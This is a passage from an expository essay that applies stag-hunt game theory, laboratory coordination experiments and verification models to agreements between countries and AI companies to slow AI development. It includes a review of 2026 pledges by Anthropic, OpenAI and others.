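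The experiment gives weaker evidence for the effect in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people reckless, than for the idea that people respond to unsafe play with unsafe play. When both players had just played safe, the one who was behind was more likely to turn unsafe, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a player had been unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimated effect was reversed, with players who were further ahead more likely to be unsafe again.

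## How much trust a stag hunt demands

A hunter who prefers the stag should go after it only if the other hunter is likely enough to do the same. How likely that has to be depends on the payoffs.

### The trust threshold

Suppose a player thinks the other will cooperate with probability p. On average, cooperating is then worth pR + (1−p)S, and not cooperating is worth pT + (1−p)P. Cooperating is at least as good when

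p(R−T) ≥ (1−p)(P−S).

Here R−T is what a player misses by failing to join a partner who cooperates, and P−S is what a player loses by cooperating alone. The lowest p that satisfies the condition is the trust threshold:

(P−S) / ((R−T) + (P−S))

In Skyrms's stag hunt, where the stag pays 4 and the hare 3, R−T is 1 and P−S is 3, so the threshold is 75%. A hunter who is 70% sure of his partner expects 2.8 from the stag and 3 from the hare, so he hunts hare, although he wants the stag hunt to happen and thinks his partner will probably turn up. His partner may be making the same calculation. Even a hunter who fully trusts his partner's intentions may doubt that his partner trusts him as much.

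In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two criteria for choosing between equilibria. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does, as hunting stag together always does in a stag hunt. Risk dominance compares what players lose by departing alone from each equilibrium. In a symmetric game with two choices, the hare is risk-dominant if P−S is larger than R−T, that is, if the threshold is above 50%. When the criteria conflicted, they gave priority to payoff dominance.

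Since risk dominance assumes even odds, a player with good evidence about what the other will do should go by that evidence instead.

### The threshold in an AI race

In the RAND model, P−S is equal to g, the expected gain from a better chance of coming first, and R−T is equal to c−g, where c is the shared cost. The trust threshold is therefore simply g/c. With g at 1.6, as in the earlier example, it falls as the shared cost rises:

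| Shared cost | Trust threshold | Risk-dominant choice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | Accelerate |
| 3 | 53% | Accelerate |
| 4 | 40% | Hold back |
| 16 | 10% | Hold back |

Holding back becomes risk-dominant once c is more than twice g, here a cost above 3.2. When the cost is between 1.6 and 3.2, a country can prefer mutual restraint and still accelerate because it thinks its rival is as likely to race as not. Its acceleration therefore doesn't prove that it is trying to exploit its rival.

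At a cost of 100, accelerating makes sense only for a country that is more than 98% sure its rival will do the same.

The threshold also falls if coming first matters less. Suppose the payoff for coming second rises from 2 to 6, perhaps because the winner has promised to share the technology and the other country believes it. That halves g and, at a cost of 3, lowers the threshold from 53% to 27%, even though neither country has become more trustworthy.

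### More hunters

Suppose now that the stag pays each hunter 10, the hare pays 3, and a stag hunt fails unless everyone joins. With two hunters the threshold is 30%. With more, 30% is the required probability that all the others will join. If they decide independently and each joins with probability q, the chance that all of them do in a group of n is q to the power n−1. Setting this equal to 30% gives the trust that a hunter needs to have in each of the others:

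| Size of group | Trust needed in each other hunter |
|---|---|
| 2 | 30% |
| 4 | 67% |
| 10 | 87% |
| 100 | 98.8% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% |

The last row is Hume's meadow with a thousand owners. Nobody in it has to be selfish for the plan to fail.

Both assumptions behind the table can overstate the trust needed. If the others all follow one leader, they will join or stay away together, and the threshold stays close to 30% however many there are. Many projects can also succeed without everyone. If ten hunters can manage with one missing, and anyone who stays away gets only a hare, the trust needed in each falls from 87% to 75%. In an agreement to slow AI development, the number of companies whose refusal would wreck it therefore matters more than the number invited.

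### Where groups drift

Several theorists have tried to work out which equilibrium a group will end up in, and two well-known answers from 1993 favour the risk-dominant one.

Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob studied a population that plays the same game repeatedly. Players usually choose the best reply to the population's recent play, but occasionally make mistakes. Take 100 hunters with a threshold of 75%. If all of them hunt stag, about 25 must switch to hare by mistake at the same time before hare becomes the best choice for the rest. Moving the population from hare to stag takes about 75 simultaneous mistakes. When mistakes are rare, 75 at once are far less likely than 25, so in the long run the population mostly hunts hare.

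The long run may take a very long time to arrive. If each hunter makes a mistake 1% of the time, even 25 simultaneous mistakes will practically never happen, so a group that starts with stag will go on hunting it for as long as anyone cares about.

Skyrms, citing work by Glenn Ellison, reports that the change can be much quicker when people deal only with their neighbours. If the hunters stand in a circle, a stag hunter with one neighbour of each kind averages 2 but could have had 3 by hunting hare, so he switches. Two adjacent hare hunters are enough to convert the whole circle, as hare hunting spreads one place in each direction every round.

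Skyrms also describes a group in which everyone deals only with a central "Huntsman", who changes his habits less often than the others. If all of them are hunting hare and he switches to stag, the rest will probably follow within two rounds. They follow him from stag to hare just as readily, and the group spends about half its time hunting each. So whether a group drifts towards hare depends on who responds to whom.

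The other answer comes from Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme, whose "global games" are models in which players are slightly unsure of the payoffs. Suppose two hunters get 4 each for hunting a stag together, nothing for hunting it alone, and h for a hare. The value of h varies from day to day, and each hunter observes it with his own small error.

A hunter who observes h above 4 hunts hare whatever he expects the other to do. One who observes it just below 4 thinks there is about an even chance that the other has seen a figure above 4 and will hunt hare. The stag is then worth at most about 2 to him, so he hunts hare too. Since both can work this out, the same argument applies to someone who observes a slightly lower figure, and so on down to 2. A similar argument runs upwards from 0, below which a hare is worth less than nothing and everyone hunts stag. The two arguments meet at 2, where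 the threshold, h/4, passes 50%, so the hunters go for stag when h is below 2 and hare when it is above.

This justifies the even odds in risk dominance, but only through a long chain of reasoning that each player must expect the other to follow. In a 2000 experiment by Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio, groups of eight people played 75 slightly different stag hunts in pairs. Devetag and Ortmann (2006) call it perhaps the most intriguing study of its kind in *When and Why?*, their survey of laboratory stag hunts. The stag paid 1, and the safe option paid a new random amount between 0 and 1 each time, which was also the threshold. When the threshold was above 50%, where risk dominance favours the safe option, players still chose the stag 65% of the time in the first ten rounds and about 90% of the time in the last ten.

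### The minimum-effort experiments

The best-known evidence of coordination failure comes from *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). In groups of 14 to 16, students from Texas A&M University each chose a number from 1 to 7, which stood for effort. According to Crawford's *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (1991), each player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number anyone in the group chose, minus 10 cents times their own number.

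Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned 10 cents. The players could not talk, and after each round they usually learned only the lowest number.

If a player expects each of the others to choose either 7 or 1, choosing 7 instead of 1 gains 60 cents if they all choose 7 and loses 60 cents if any of them chooses 1. Choosing 7 therefore makes sense only if the chance that everyone else will choose it is at least 50%. In a group of 15, that means being about 95% confident that each of the other 14 will choose 7.

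The students' first choices varied widely, but by the tenth round 72% had come down to 1. Van Huyck and colleagues then removed the cost of effort, so that nobody could lose by choosing 7. 84% chose it immediately, and 96% did by the fifth round. This suggests that the students had understood the game well enough, and it also let them experience succeeding together. But when the researchers restored the cost, 84% came down to 1 within five rounds.

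Some of the same students then played in pairs, with the original payoffs. Of those who kept the same partner, 90% reached 7 within seven rounds, while the choices of those who changed partners every round showed no clear trend. The lack of a trend fits the arithmetic quite well, since a pair's threshold is exactly 50% and neither extreme is risk-dominant. Players with a fixed partner have a further reason to choose a high number, because it may persuade their partner to follow.

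### Ways out

Devetag and Ortmann report that other researchers have reproduced the collapse with groups of 6 to 14, but have also found many ways to prevent it. Players do better when the best outcome pays more, when effort costs less, and when groups are smaller. Di Girolamo (2015) confirmed the effect of group size with groups of three and six. Smaller steps or more rounds, with less at stake in each, also help because players risk less to find out whether others will follow them in raising their effort.

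Roberto Weber's experiments started with small groups and enlarged them slowly. If newcomers saw the group's record before joining, the group could sustain high effort as it grew. This seems a promising approach to Hume's problem, because a newcomer who has watched nine people cooperate does not need to guess whether each of them will.

Another method was to auction places in the game. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1993) did this with a related game, in which earnings depended on the group's median choice instead of its lowest. Someone who pays a high price presumably expects to earn it back, and the other players can see this. Groups came close to the best outcome after an auction but never without one. The auction may also have worked by selecting optimistic players, which would make it less useful where the participants are fixed in advance, as the leading AI developers more or less are.

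Devetag and Ortmann conclude that coordination failure is likely to be the exception, in the laboratory and outside it, because the things that help, such as talking, repeated dealings and seeing what others do, are common in ordinary life. They acknowledge that a list of experiments cannot settle how often coordination fails in the world. Many of the remedies also depend on failure doing little harm. A student whose partners let him down lost 60 cents and could try again in the next round. A country that paused alone at the wrong moment might not get another chance, which is an argument for slowing down in small steps.

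### Whether a promise helps

The simplest remedy is for players to tell each other what they intend to do. Economists call this "cheap talk" if it doesn't directly affect payoffs and binds nobody. In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that cheap talk should make no difference in some stag hunts. His example has R = 9, T = 8, P = 7 and S = 0, which gives a threshold of 87.5%.

A player who means to hunt stag wants the other to hunt stag too. So does a player who means to hunt hare, because he gets 8 (T) if the other hunts stag and only 7 (P) if the other hunts hare. Both have a reason to promise to hunt stag, so the promise, as Aumann put it, "conveys no information about what the players will do". The problem does not arise when T equals P, as in Skyrms's hunt, because a hare hunter then gains nothing by misleading the other player.

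The AI race in the RAND model has Aumann's problem. At a shared cost of 3, a country that accelerates gets a payoff of 4.6 if its rival holds back and 3 if its rival also accelerates. Each country therefore wants its rival to believe it will pause, whether it plans to pause or accelerate.

The economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin found the argument strong but suspected that talk would work anyway. A player who expects to be believed does best to keep the promise, because R is greater than T. Whether a promise is believable then depends on whether people believe such promises, and theory alone does not decide that. Harsanyi sided with Aumann, writing in 1995 that the argument had convinced him to give up payoff dominance and use only risk dominance.

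Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this question with 252 people in Barcelona, mostly students. In each round, one member of a pair could send the other a written note stating an intended choice, and then both chose. All three versions of the game had Aumann's problem. The last two columns give the share of rounds in which both players hunted stag.

| R, T, P, S | Trust threshold | No note | With a note |
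|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 80, 70, 50 | 67% | 21% | 84% |
| 90, 80, 70, 10 | 86% | 13% | 88% |
| 90, 80, 70, 0 | 87.5% | 17% | 86% |

Nearly all the notes were promises to hunt stag, and about 94% of the people who sent or received such a promise then hunted stag. That rate is above all three thresholds, so it made sense to believe the promises. Without notes, players chose stag only about 35% of the time, so hunting hare was the better choice.

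Charness ran a prisoner's dilemma in the same way to see whether people simply feel bound by what they have written. Senders promised to cooperate in 79% of rounds but kept only about one promise in ten. Cheap talk worked only when a sender who was believed earned more by keeping the promise than by breaking it.

The order of events mattered too. When senders had to choose before writing the note, and receivers knew this, the share of rounds in which both hunted stag fell to 38%. Two of the six groups still cooperated almost all the time, while two others quickly gave up. People seem to trust a statement of intent more when the speaker can't already have acted against it, even though the order should logically make no difference. A company might likewise be trusted less if it announces a slowdown after ordering the chips for a faster pace.

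Aumann's argument found more support in an experiment by Clark, Kay and Sefton, *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?* (2000), in which both players sent messages. Charness reports that 81% of messages promised stag but players hunted it only 42% of the time, compared with 19% when they could not communicate. Even after both had promised stag, only half of the choices were for stag, compared with 96% in a version where T equalled P. When Charness used the first version's payoffs but had only one player send a note, both players hunted stag 84% of the time. The difference might come from one-way messages, from handwriting instead of computers, or from differences between the participants, and nobody has separated these explanations.

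These results suggest that Aumann was wrong to think promises would have no effect, but right that it is harder to trust a speaker who would gain from being believed whether or not they intend to keep their promise. The players had only a few cents to lose and no reason to dislike each other, so rival governments may well find each other's promises less convincing.

### The case for expecting rabbit

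The LessWrong essay *The Schelling Choice is “Rabbit”, not “Stag”* applies the stag hunt to everyday projects. It argues that the Schelling choice, the one people expect of each other without discussing it, is usually the safe option (called "rabbit" here instead of "hare"), and that people who assume otherwise exhaust themselves on plans nobody else has joined and then resent the others for "defecting".

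Its main example comes from Duncan Sabien. Five hunters share whatever they catch. Hunting stag costs each of them 5 and the stag is worth 50, but it escapes if anyone leaves his place. Hunting rabbit costs 1 and brings in 3. If all five hunt stag, each gains 5, and if all hunt rabbit, each gains 2. If one of them, Blake, quietly goes after a rabbit while the rest hunt stag, he loses 0.4 and the others lose 4.4 each.

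On these figures, a hunter should go for the stag only if there is at least a 46% chance that all four others will. If they decide independently, he needs to be about 82% confident in each of them.

The hunters also have different reserves. Alexis has 15 units, so she can lose 4.4 in a failed hunt and carry on. Elliott has 5, so the same loss would leave him with 0.6, which is not enough even to hunt rabbit the next day. He therefore needs far more assurance than Alexis does, and she may think he is uncommitted. If she gives him one of her units, he will have 1.6 left after a failed hunt and can carry on too.

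The essay distinguishes turning down a project from breaking a promise. Somebody who says he will pay the rent and doesn't has defected, while somebody who thinks a project is unimportant, or who won't make a burdensome change until enough others are ready, has chosen rabbit. A vague nod is harder to classify, because the organiser may take it for a promise of ten hours' work when the person nodding had one hour in mind. In Sabien's example, Blake's silence causes the damage, as it does whenever someone chooses rabbit without warning the others.

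One objection is that people already expect others to choose stag in many situations. Most people leave their neighbours' belongings alone and expect the same in return, without discussing it first. Another is that few projects collapse when one person stays away, so all-or-nothing examples make cooperation look more fragile than it usually is. The experiments with written notes also suggest that cooperation is less fragile, since a single sentence often changed what people expected.

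Someone who turns down a stag hunt may distrust the other hunters, but they may also doubt that the stag would be a better outcome. In the essay's anecdote, the author was irritated by rambling strategy meetings at work, and at one of them he took out his laptop and stopped listening. A colleague later explained that he needed the rambling to reach a firm decision. The author had thought of focused meetings as the stag, but his colleague did not think they would be an improvement.

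Advice to expect others to hunt rabbit can also be self-fulfilling. It is sensible for one person in a group that has not agreed on anything, but if everyone follows it, each person has more reason to hunt rabbit. The same goes for the claim that nothing can stop the AI race. The more people in AI companies and governments believe it, the less likely each is to expect the others to hold back.

The essay suggests keeping enough in reserve to survive several nasty surprises, looking for improvements that need little help from others, and building a reputation for reliability. It doesn't recommend hunting rabbit forever, and suggests that people occasionally run a "kickstarter" for a stag hunt, named after the website where backers pay only if a project attracts enough pledges. Each hunter promises to hunt the stag if enough others promise too, and otherwise keeps hunting rabbits. A hunter who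 signs up won't end up hunting the stag alone unless somebody else who signed breaks their promise.

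## Verification and conditional promises in agreements to slow AI

A kickstarter, a promise that binds only if enough others join, raises S, the payoff from cooperating when the other side doesn't, so a party needs less trust to cooperate. Inspection mainly lowers T, the payoff from defecting while the other side cooperates, because a cheat may get caught. It also raises S by warning the honest side that the other is cheating. Taking small steps in turn reduces what a party can lose before it finds out that the other has stopped cooperating.

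### Promises that bind only if others act

Economists call a kickstarter an assurance contract. In the RAND example with a shared cost of 3, R is 6, T is 4.6, P is 3 and S is 1.4. If both countries must sign before either holds back, a country that signs alone keeps racing and gets 3. As long as signatories keep their word, this raises S to the level of P and lowers the trust threshold from 53% to zero, so signing might help a country and can't hurt it. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed strengthening the incentive to sign by paying signatories a small bonus if the contract fails.

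Signatures are less reliable in a prisoner's dilemma. At a shared cost of 1, a country that signs and then secretly accelerates gets 6.6 instead of 6. Signing doesn't remove that incentive, so someone has to enforce the agreement or watch for cheating.

The number of signatures needed to bring the contract into force also matters. Suppose a company will slow down only if its five rivals do, and each has an independent 80% chance of signing. The chance that all five sign is 33%, but the chance that at least four do is 74%. A company that insists on all five avoids slowing down while a rival stays outside the contract, but its promise will probably never take effect.

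### Small steps

Suppose the two countries divide the pause and its payoffs evenly into ten stages, and each stops cooperating as soon as the other does. A country that holds back alone in the first stage then loses 0.16 instead of 1.6, because it starts racing in the second. If both countries complete all ten stages, each gets 6. A country that accelerates at the start while the other holds back gets 0.46 in the first stage and 0.3 in each of the other nine, or 3.16 in total. Holding back therefore risks 0.16 for a chance of gaining 2.84, and the trust threshold falls from 53% to about 5%.

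The same division turns the version with a shared loss of 1 into a stag hunt with a threshold of 16%, as long as the countries don't treat the tenth stage as a last chance to cheat.

Each country has to see what the other did in one stage before starting the next. The danger also has to be spread across stages, because if one side could win the race within a single stage, stopping afterwards would not protect the other.

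In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic considered testing each other's commercially available models for safety problems, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI And Anthropic Negotiate Deal To Stress Test Each Other's AI Systems*. Neither would keep the other's data, and either could withdraw without losing much. But testing models already on sale would reveal little about what each company is developing.

### Plan A

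Inspection matters most when the parties could cheat in secret. One detailed proposal is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen among the plan's six authors. The group's announcement, *AI 2040*, presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted.

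Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, summarises the deal, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its computing power ("compute"), inspectors count chips and audit data centres, training takes place only in audited clusters, and research is open to view.

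*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, claims that about 99% of the compute that matters for AI sits in data centres large enough to declare, and that the initial inspection hardware would cost less than $10 billion, adding perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Under the plan it describes, if the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the chips the other had installed since signing. It might use remote kill switches, or the data centres might be built in third countries (American ones in Mongolia, Chinese ones in Canada), where attacking them would be less likely to start a war.

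In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, while keeping today's safe applications available.

Both proposals work only if each country can detect cheating in time to respond. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how long that remains possible during a pause.

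### The price of deterring a cheat

In Gan's game, one country, the leader, proposes an amount of monitoring, and the other, the follower, accepts or refuses. If the follower refuses, both countries race and each gets P, the same as if there had been no proposal. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each then chooses whether to pause or secretly advance.

If only one country advances, inspectors may discover it in time for the other to respond by restarting its own programme, and both then get P. Otherwise, the cheat gets T and the honest country gets S.

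For his main example, Gan supposes that each country values survival at 1 and sole control of the technology at 4. The countries share control equally unless one breaks away. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Before the cost of monitoring, the payoffs are:

- R = 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5
- T = 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2
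- P = 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0
- S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Compared with complying, a country gains 0.7 if it cheats successfully and loses 1.5 if it is caught in time. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32%. The threat to resume racing is credible because a country that discovers cheating gets 1.0 by racing and only 0.6 by continuing to wait.

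At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, so inspectors have 12 months to find a secret programme. Enough monitoring to give them a 32% chance costs each country 0.86. Each gains 1.5 (R−P) by pausing instead of racing, so the agreement still leaves both better off. If deterrent monitoring cost more than 1.5, a country would do better to refuse and race. With less monitoring, it would do better to sign and cheat. In general, when the two countries have the same payoffs, they can sustain a pause only if

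(k/w) × ln((T−P)/(R−P)) ≤ R−P,

where k is the cost of a unit of monitoring and w is the number of months in which a discovery would still be useful. The left side is the cost of deterring a cheat, and the right side is what each country gains from the pause. When the countries differ, there must be enough monitoring to deter the one that is harder to deter, at a cost that neither would refuse to pay.

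If T is below R, as in a stag hunt, the logarithm is negative and deterrence requires no monitoring. Inspection might still be worthwhile because it reassures each side that the other has paused.

Even in Gan's prisoner's dilemma, meeting the condition only makes cooperation possible. It is still an equilibrium for both countries to sign and then secretly race. With the least monitoring that deters cheating, a country that expects its rival to comply does equally well by complying or cheating, so any doubt about the rival makes cheating the better choice. More monitoring would lower the trust threshold. If the countries spent the whole 1.5 on it at the start of the pause, the threshold would fall to about 36%, but they would then gain nothing by signing.

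Deterrence also leaves considerable risk, because a country that cheated despite a 32% chance of timely discovery would succeed 68% of the time. A government that wanted better odds would have to pay for more monitoring than the condition requires.

### Why the agreement runs out of time

In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months even while both countries pause, because they keep building data centres for other uses. A country that starts cheating later has more chips to cheat with, so the follower catches up faster even though the visible gap between the two countries' AI has not changed.

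| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of deterrent monitoring | What remains of the 1.5 gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The gain is used up at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but neither country would agree to pay for them.

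Changing the assumptions moves the date a long way:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both sides do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

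Matched safety research makes the pause safer. Gan reduces the chance of a catastrophe during mutual restraint from 10% to 6.8%, which raises R, the payoff when both countries hold back, from 2.5 to 2.6. Both countries then have more to gain from the agreement and less to gain from breaking it.

With monitoring at half the cost, cooperation doesn't have to break down at the limit of 31.8 months. The pause in the example lasts 36 months, and the remaining 4.2 months are too short for a cheat to catch up before the scheduled restart. At double the cost, deterrence would take 1.72 of each country's payoff on the first day, already more than the 1.5 the country would gain.

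The calibration is illustrative. Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and that the dates are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. The dates also depend on the risks the two governments perceive. Gan bases the pace of AI development on a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. If both governments believed that, the leader would at first prefer to keep waiting than to restart such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart would not deter anyone. Cooperation would be supportable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If both governments put the full-speed risk at 25%, the pause would be worth less to them, and cooperation would be supportable only until month 0.1.

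Another assumption is that a follower wins something decisive by passing the frozen leader. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the leader, but the leader then restarts and still reaches the final milestone first. If only the final milestone mattered, the follower would have much less reason to cheat.

Plan A's pause lasts five years, so it would run past all of these dates. Its provision for destroying new chips might push the dates back, because in Gan's example a cheat can use everything it has built during the pause. The terms of an agreement may have to change as the pause goes on, since inspections that are adequate in the first month could be far too slow two years later.

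### Promises by AI companies in 2026

In 2026, AI companies made several promises about slowing down, with no treaty and little outside inspection. Some, but not all, of these promises depended on what rivals did.

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it revised the pledge in February. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under the old pledge, Anthropic might have had to accept S, the payoff for holding back alone. The new condition limits the pledge to cases in which holding back alone would hurt the company less, because a company with a large lead can lose some of it and still be ahead.

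By June, Anthropic had also made a promise that resembled an assurance contract. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on techtrenches.dev, the company would slow down only if every rival did the same. The blogger called this "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". That is a fair objection to requiring unanimity, but it doesn't show that Anthropic was insincere. A company that wanted a general slowdown but feared slowing down alone might make the same promise.

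In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
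3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Sam Altman said within hours that OpenAI would match the commitment to evaluators, which was a successful reciprocal move, though not a slowdown. The second step of Amodei's plan would require companies to give something up together, but his outline of it specified neither a rate of progress nor which companies would have to join. Elon Musk endorsed the essay, but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public.

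Mark Zuckerberg of Meta openly disagreed, implying that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointing to Meta's own decision to delay a model, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Meta had not agreed to anything, so this was a refusal rather than a breach. Meta's refusal would have released Anthropic from a promise that required every rival to join, but not from one that required only most of them.

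President Trump also rejected a slowdown. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes him saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. So the companies that wanted coordination had neither the government support Amodei thought they needed nor an obvious partner for the third step.

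### Developments since October

On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay and announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. The delay did not depend on what any rival did. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its security by January. A few hours after the essay, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published a statement proposing flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass people, rather than a matching delay.

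Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using a more capable new model to help develop later ones. Amodei wants the law to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days, because he thinks voluntary measures are not enough.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei describing six weeks as "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's model suggests the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and a 60–90 day wait required of everyone would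 postpone it by about two months. These are uncertain estimates from a group that favours a much longer slowdown. Amodei's claim is compatible with the model's small estimate, since a delay can reduce a company's lead without giving the world much more time.

These measures were a modest test of unilateral restraint and do not show how Anthropic would respond if all its rivals offered to stop. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, would like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties. Amodei has called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and partly because he thinks AI can be built safely. An agreement that included those states would address only the first reason.

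Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research first, to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. The United States would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing. This is a conditional promise that starts with a unilateral pause. Pausing first carries some risk of S, the outcome where the United States holds back while China races, but it is meant to make the offer more believable.

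### What outsiders could check

Product releases are public, and they continued. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* lists new offerings from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the first eight days of October. These releases are weak evidence against a slowdown, because companies may finish and sell existing models while developing the next ones more carefully.

The six-week delay is harder to check. As the techtrenches.dev post points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training begin. In October, Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the documents for its stock market listing, where false statements carry legal risk, so the blogger believes something was postponed. That legal risk gives investors and rivals some reason to believe the announcement, but much less than an inspector's report would.

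Researchers from Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit, examined Anthropic's pace by studying internal data and interviewing staff. They concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The review shows that an outside group can learn something important and unflattering about a company's progress if the company lets it in. It isn't evidence that Anthropic broke a commitment, because it began before the September essay and was separate from the promised evaluators.

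According to Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, OpenAI published figures on how the "perplexity" of its models had improved during initial training and asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A common measure could help companies agree on a pace of development, but someone would still have to check that they reported the figures honestly and included unreleased models.

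### Secrets, antitrust and incumbents

Inspection can reveal a country's secrets as well as whether it is complying. Gan cites an argument by Coe and Vaynman that arms control is rare because the transparency it needs can threaten a country's security. His own model leaves out this risk and includes only the resources spent on monitoring. If exposed secrets did additional harm equal to about three quarters of those resources, neither country in the model would accept the agreement even at the start.

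AI companies already face this problem. Anthropic redacted much of METR's report. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. Mowshowitz reports that companies have given evaluators less access than employees have, partly to protect intellectual property.

One reason to start verification with counting chips is that it reveals less than reading research does. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* instead favours opening research to everyone, so that people can learn which developments are dangerous and stop them. That would remove many of the secrets inspectors might expose, but it would also let developers who are behind catch up quickly if the agreement failed.

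Antitrust law is an obstacle even if companies trust each other, because it restricts agreements between competitors to limit output, and an agreement to develop AI more slowly could look like one. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Critics have already called the companies' informal agreement a cartel, according to International Business Times. A company can admit evaluators or delay its own model without making a deal with anyone, which may be why those steps came first. Legislation could go further by requiring all companies to slow down together. Companies would then not have to trust each other to volunteer, though they would still need to trust the regulator to catch violations.

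A slowdown may also suit the companies that are already ahead. A rule that halts everyone's progress keeps them in the lead, and rich companies can more easily afford high compliance costs. Anthropic published its second essay 11 days after listing on the stock market, which made some critics suspicious of its motives. The timing is weak evidence, but the company would have a conflict of interest whatever its motives were.

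The same problem arises between countries. In Gan's example, a pause preserves each side's share of control. If the leader's share is 60% instead of 50%, the follower gains less from the agreement and has more reason to cheat, and cooperation can be sustained only until month 2.9.

Amodei also supports restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Such restrictions might make an agreement easier to police. In Gan's model, slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens its initial catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. But if the restrictions also reduce the share of control the follower can expect, they make the agreement less attractive to it. China could then refuse the terms even if it believed that the United States would keep its word.

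## Focal points: choosing among several good agreements

Parties that trust each other completely still have to agree on terms, as Alice and Bob do in the pub game. The American economist Thomas Schelling found that people often solve such problems without talking.

### Meeting without talking

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) described several informal experiments. In one, two people have to meet in New York City but have not arranged a place or time and can't contact each other. Schelling asked people in New Haven, Connecticut, where and when they would go. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. In another, two people each call heads or tails and win a prize only if they match. Of 42 people, 36 chose heads.

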